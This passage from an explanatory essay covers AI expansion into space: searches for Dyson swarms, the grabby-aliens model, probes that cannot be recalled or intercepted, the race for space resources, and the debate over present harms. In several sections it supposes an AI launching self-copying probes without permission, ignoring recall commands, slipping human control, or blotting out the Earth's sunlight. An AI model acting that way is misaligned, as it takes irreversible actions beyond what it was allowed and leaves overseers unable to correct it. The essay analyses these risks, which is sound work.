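The Hephaistos team rejected most contaminated stars, but its seven candidates could be the few it missed. In 2025 Ren and colleagues took sharper radio images of the source near one candidate. The source is so bright and compact that it is almost certainly a galaxy with an active black hole. There is not yet convincing evidence of a swarm around any of the candidates.

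These searches could miss a lot. WISE observed wavelengths only up to 22 micrometres. A swarm at 300 K shines most strongly at about 10 micrometres, but one at 10 K peaks at about 290. The searches would therefore miss the cold, scattered computers that Garrett proposed in 2026. Abandoned swarms could also be hard to find if they soon grind themselves to dust, as Lacki calculates.

### Grabby aliens and the quiet sky

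In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed a model in which civilizations could be expanding rapidly even though we see no sign of them. They call a civilization "grabby" if it spreads fast, visibly changes the places it reaches, and prevents new civilizations from arising there. In this model, we could have appeared only in a region that no grabby civilization had reached, so their absence here tells us little about how common they are.

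Nor would we necessarily see one coming. If it starts at distance d and expands at speed v, the time between its first light and its arrival is:

warning = d ÷ v − d ÷ c

Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 0.99c, the warning would be only about ten million years, so at any given moment few places can see an expansion that hasn't already reached them. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Those estimates depend on assumptions about how many unlikely steps life needs, and on the assumption that our early date in cosmic history needs explaining.

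Silence would be strong evidence against expansion only if we had good reason to expect other AIs within view. Let N be the number of expanding civilizations we should expect to see if AIs usually spread. If they arise independently:

chance of seeing none = e^(−N)

A quiet sky would lower the probability that AIs usually spread from 50 per cent to about 5 if N is 3, but only to just under 50 if N is 0.01. Nobody knows N, but Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord estimated in 2018 that there is a 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, which makes a very small N plausible. Even if we knew what most AIs do, we couldn't be sure what a particular one would do, because its makers could give it unusual goals.

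### Launches that nobody can undo

A recall signal can catch up with a probe but can stop it only if the probe's receiver works and its software carries out the command. Stopping it by force is much harder. Suppose an AI launches a probe to the nearest star at 0.2c, and people find out ten years later and send an interceptor at 0.25c. The probe would reach the star 21 years after its launch, nearly six years before the interceptor, and might already have begun to copy itself by the time the interceptor arrived.

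Sandberg and colleagues note that decisions made before launch could bind colonies even after they lose contact with one another, and that a civilization might be unable to renegotiate its plan once it is under way. That could protect a good plan from later tampering, but it would also make a careless one hard to correct.

Control of nearby resources could become permanent much earlier. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could soon force decisions about who controls resources in space. If industry in space doubled every year, a group that began five years before its rivals would be 32 times their size by the time they started. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from claiming the Moon or planets as territory, but countries still disagree about who may own material mined there, and the treaty does not clearly cover machines that take a planet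 apart.

In another 2025 essay, MacAskill suggested that defenders may have a strong advantage once groups have settled different star systems, so the first division of the stars could last. An attacker has to carry everything across light-years, while the defender can use the energy of a whole star. This advantage isn't certain, because a 100-tonne craft that hit a target at 0.2c would release about as much energy as 45,000 megatons of TNT. That would destroy a fixed base but do little to a swarm spread around a star.

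### Harm closer to home

People could lose control of an AI long before it reached another star. With signals at light speed and a coherence window of 0.1 seconds, a single mind could be up to 15,000 km across. The Earth is about 12,700 km across, so an AI with parts all over it would fit within that limit. Ordinary optical cables are slower and follow the surface, which raises the longest round trip to about 0.2 seconds, but that is still fast enough to coordinate almost anything. An AI in one building would avoid that delay, and cooperating copies could do harm without being one mind.

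A Dyson swarm would also affect people directly. If it surrounded the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and left no gaps, the Earth would receive infrared waste heat in place of daylight. Plants can't grow on that. Leaving a gap would cost the AI very little:

share of sunlight that reaches the Earth = 1.7 × 10^17 ÷ (3.8 × 10^26) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

An AI with even a slight concern for people would have reason enough to give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The point Cappelen and colleagues make about states matters most here. But an AI with no such concern would have no reason to leave the gap, however little energy it lost by doing so.

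Some researchers think talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that a focus on hypothetical risks draws attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured only public opinion, so talk of existential risks could still divert money and lawmakers' time from present harms.

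The complaint is strongest against the interstellar part of the scenario. People are already deciding who controls AI systems, what those systems may do unsupervised and who can shut them down, while nobody needs to decide this decade what a probe should do at Proxima Centauri.
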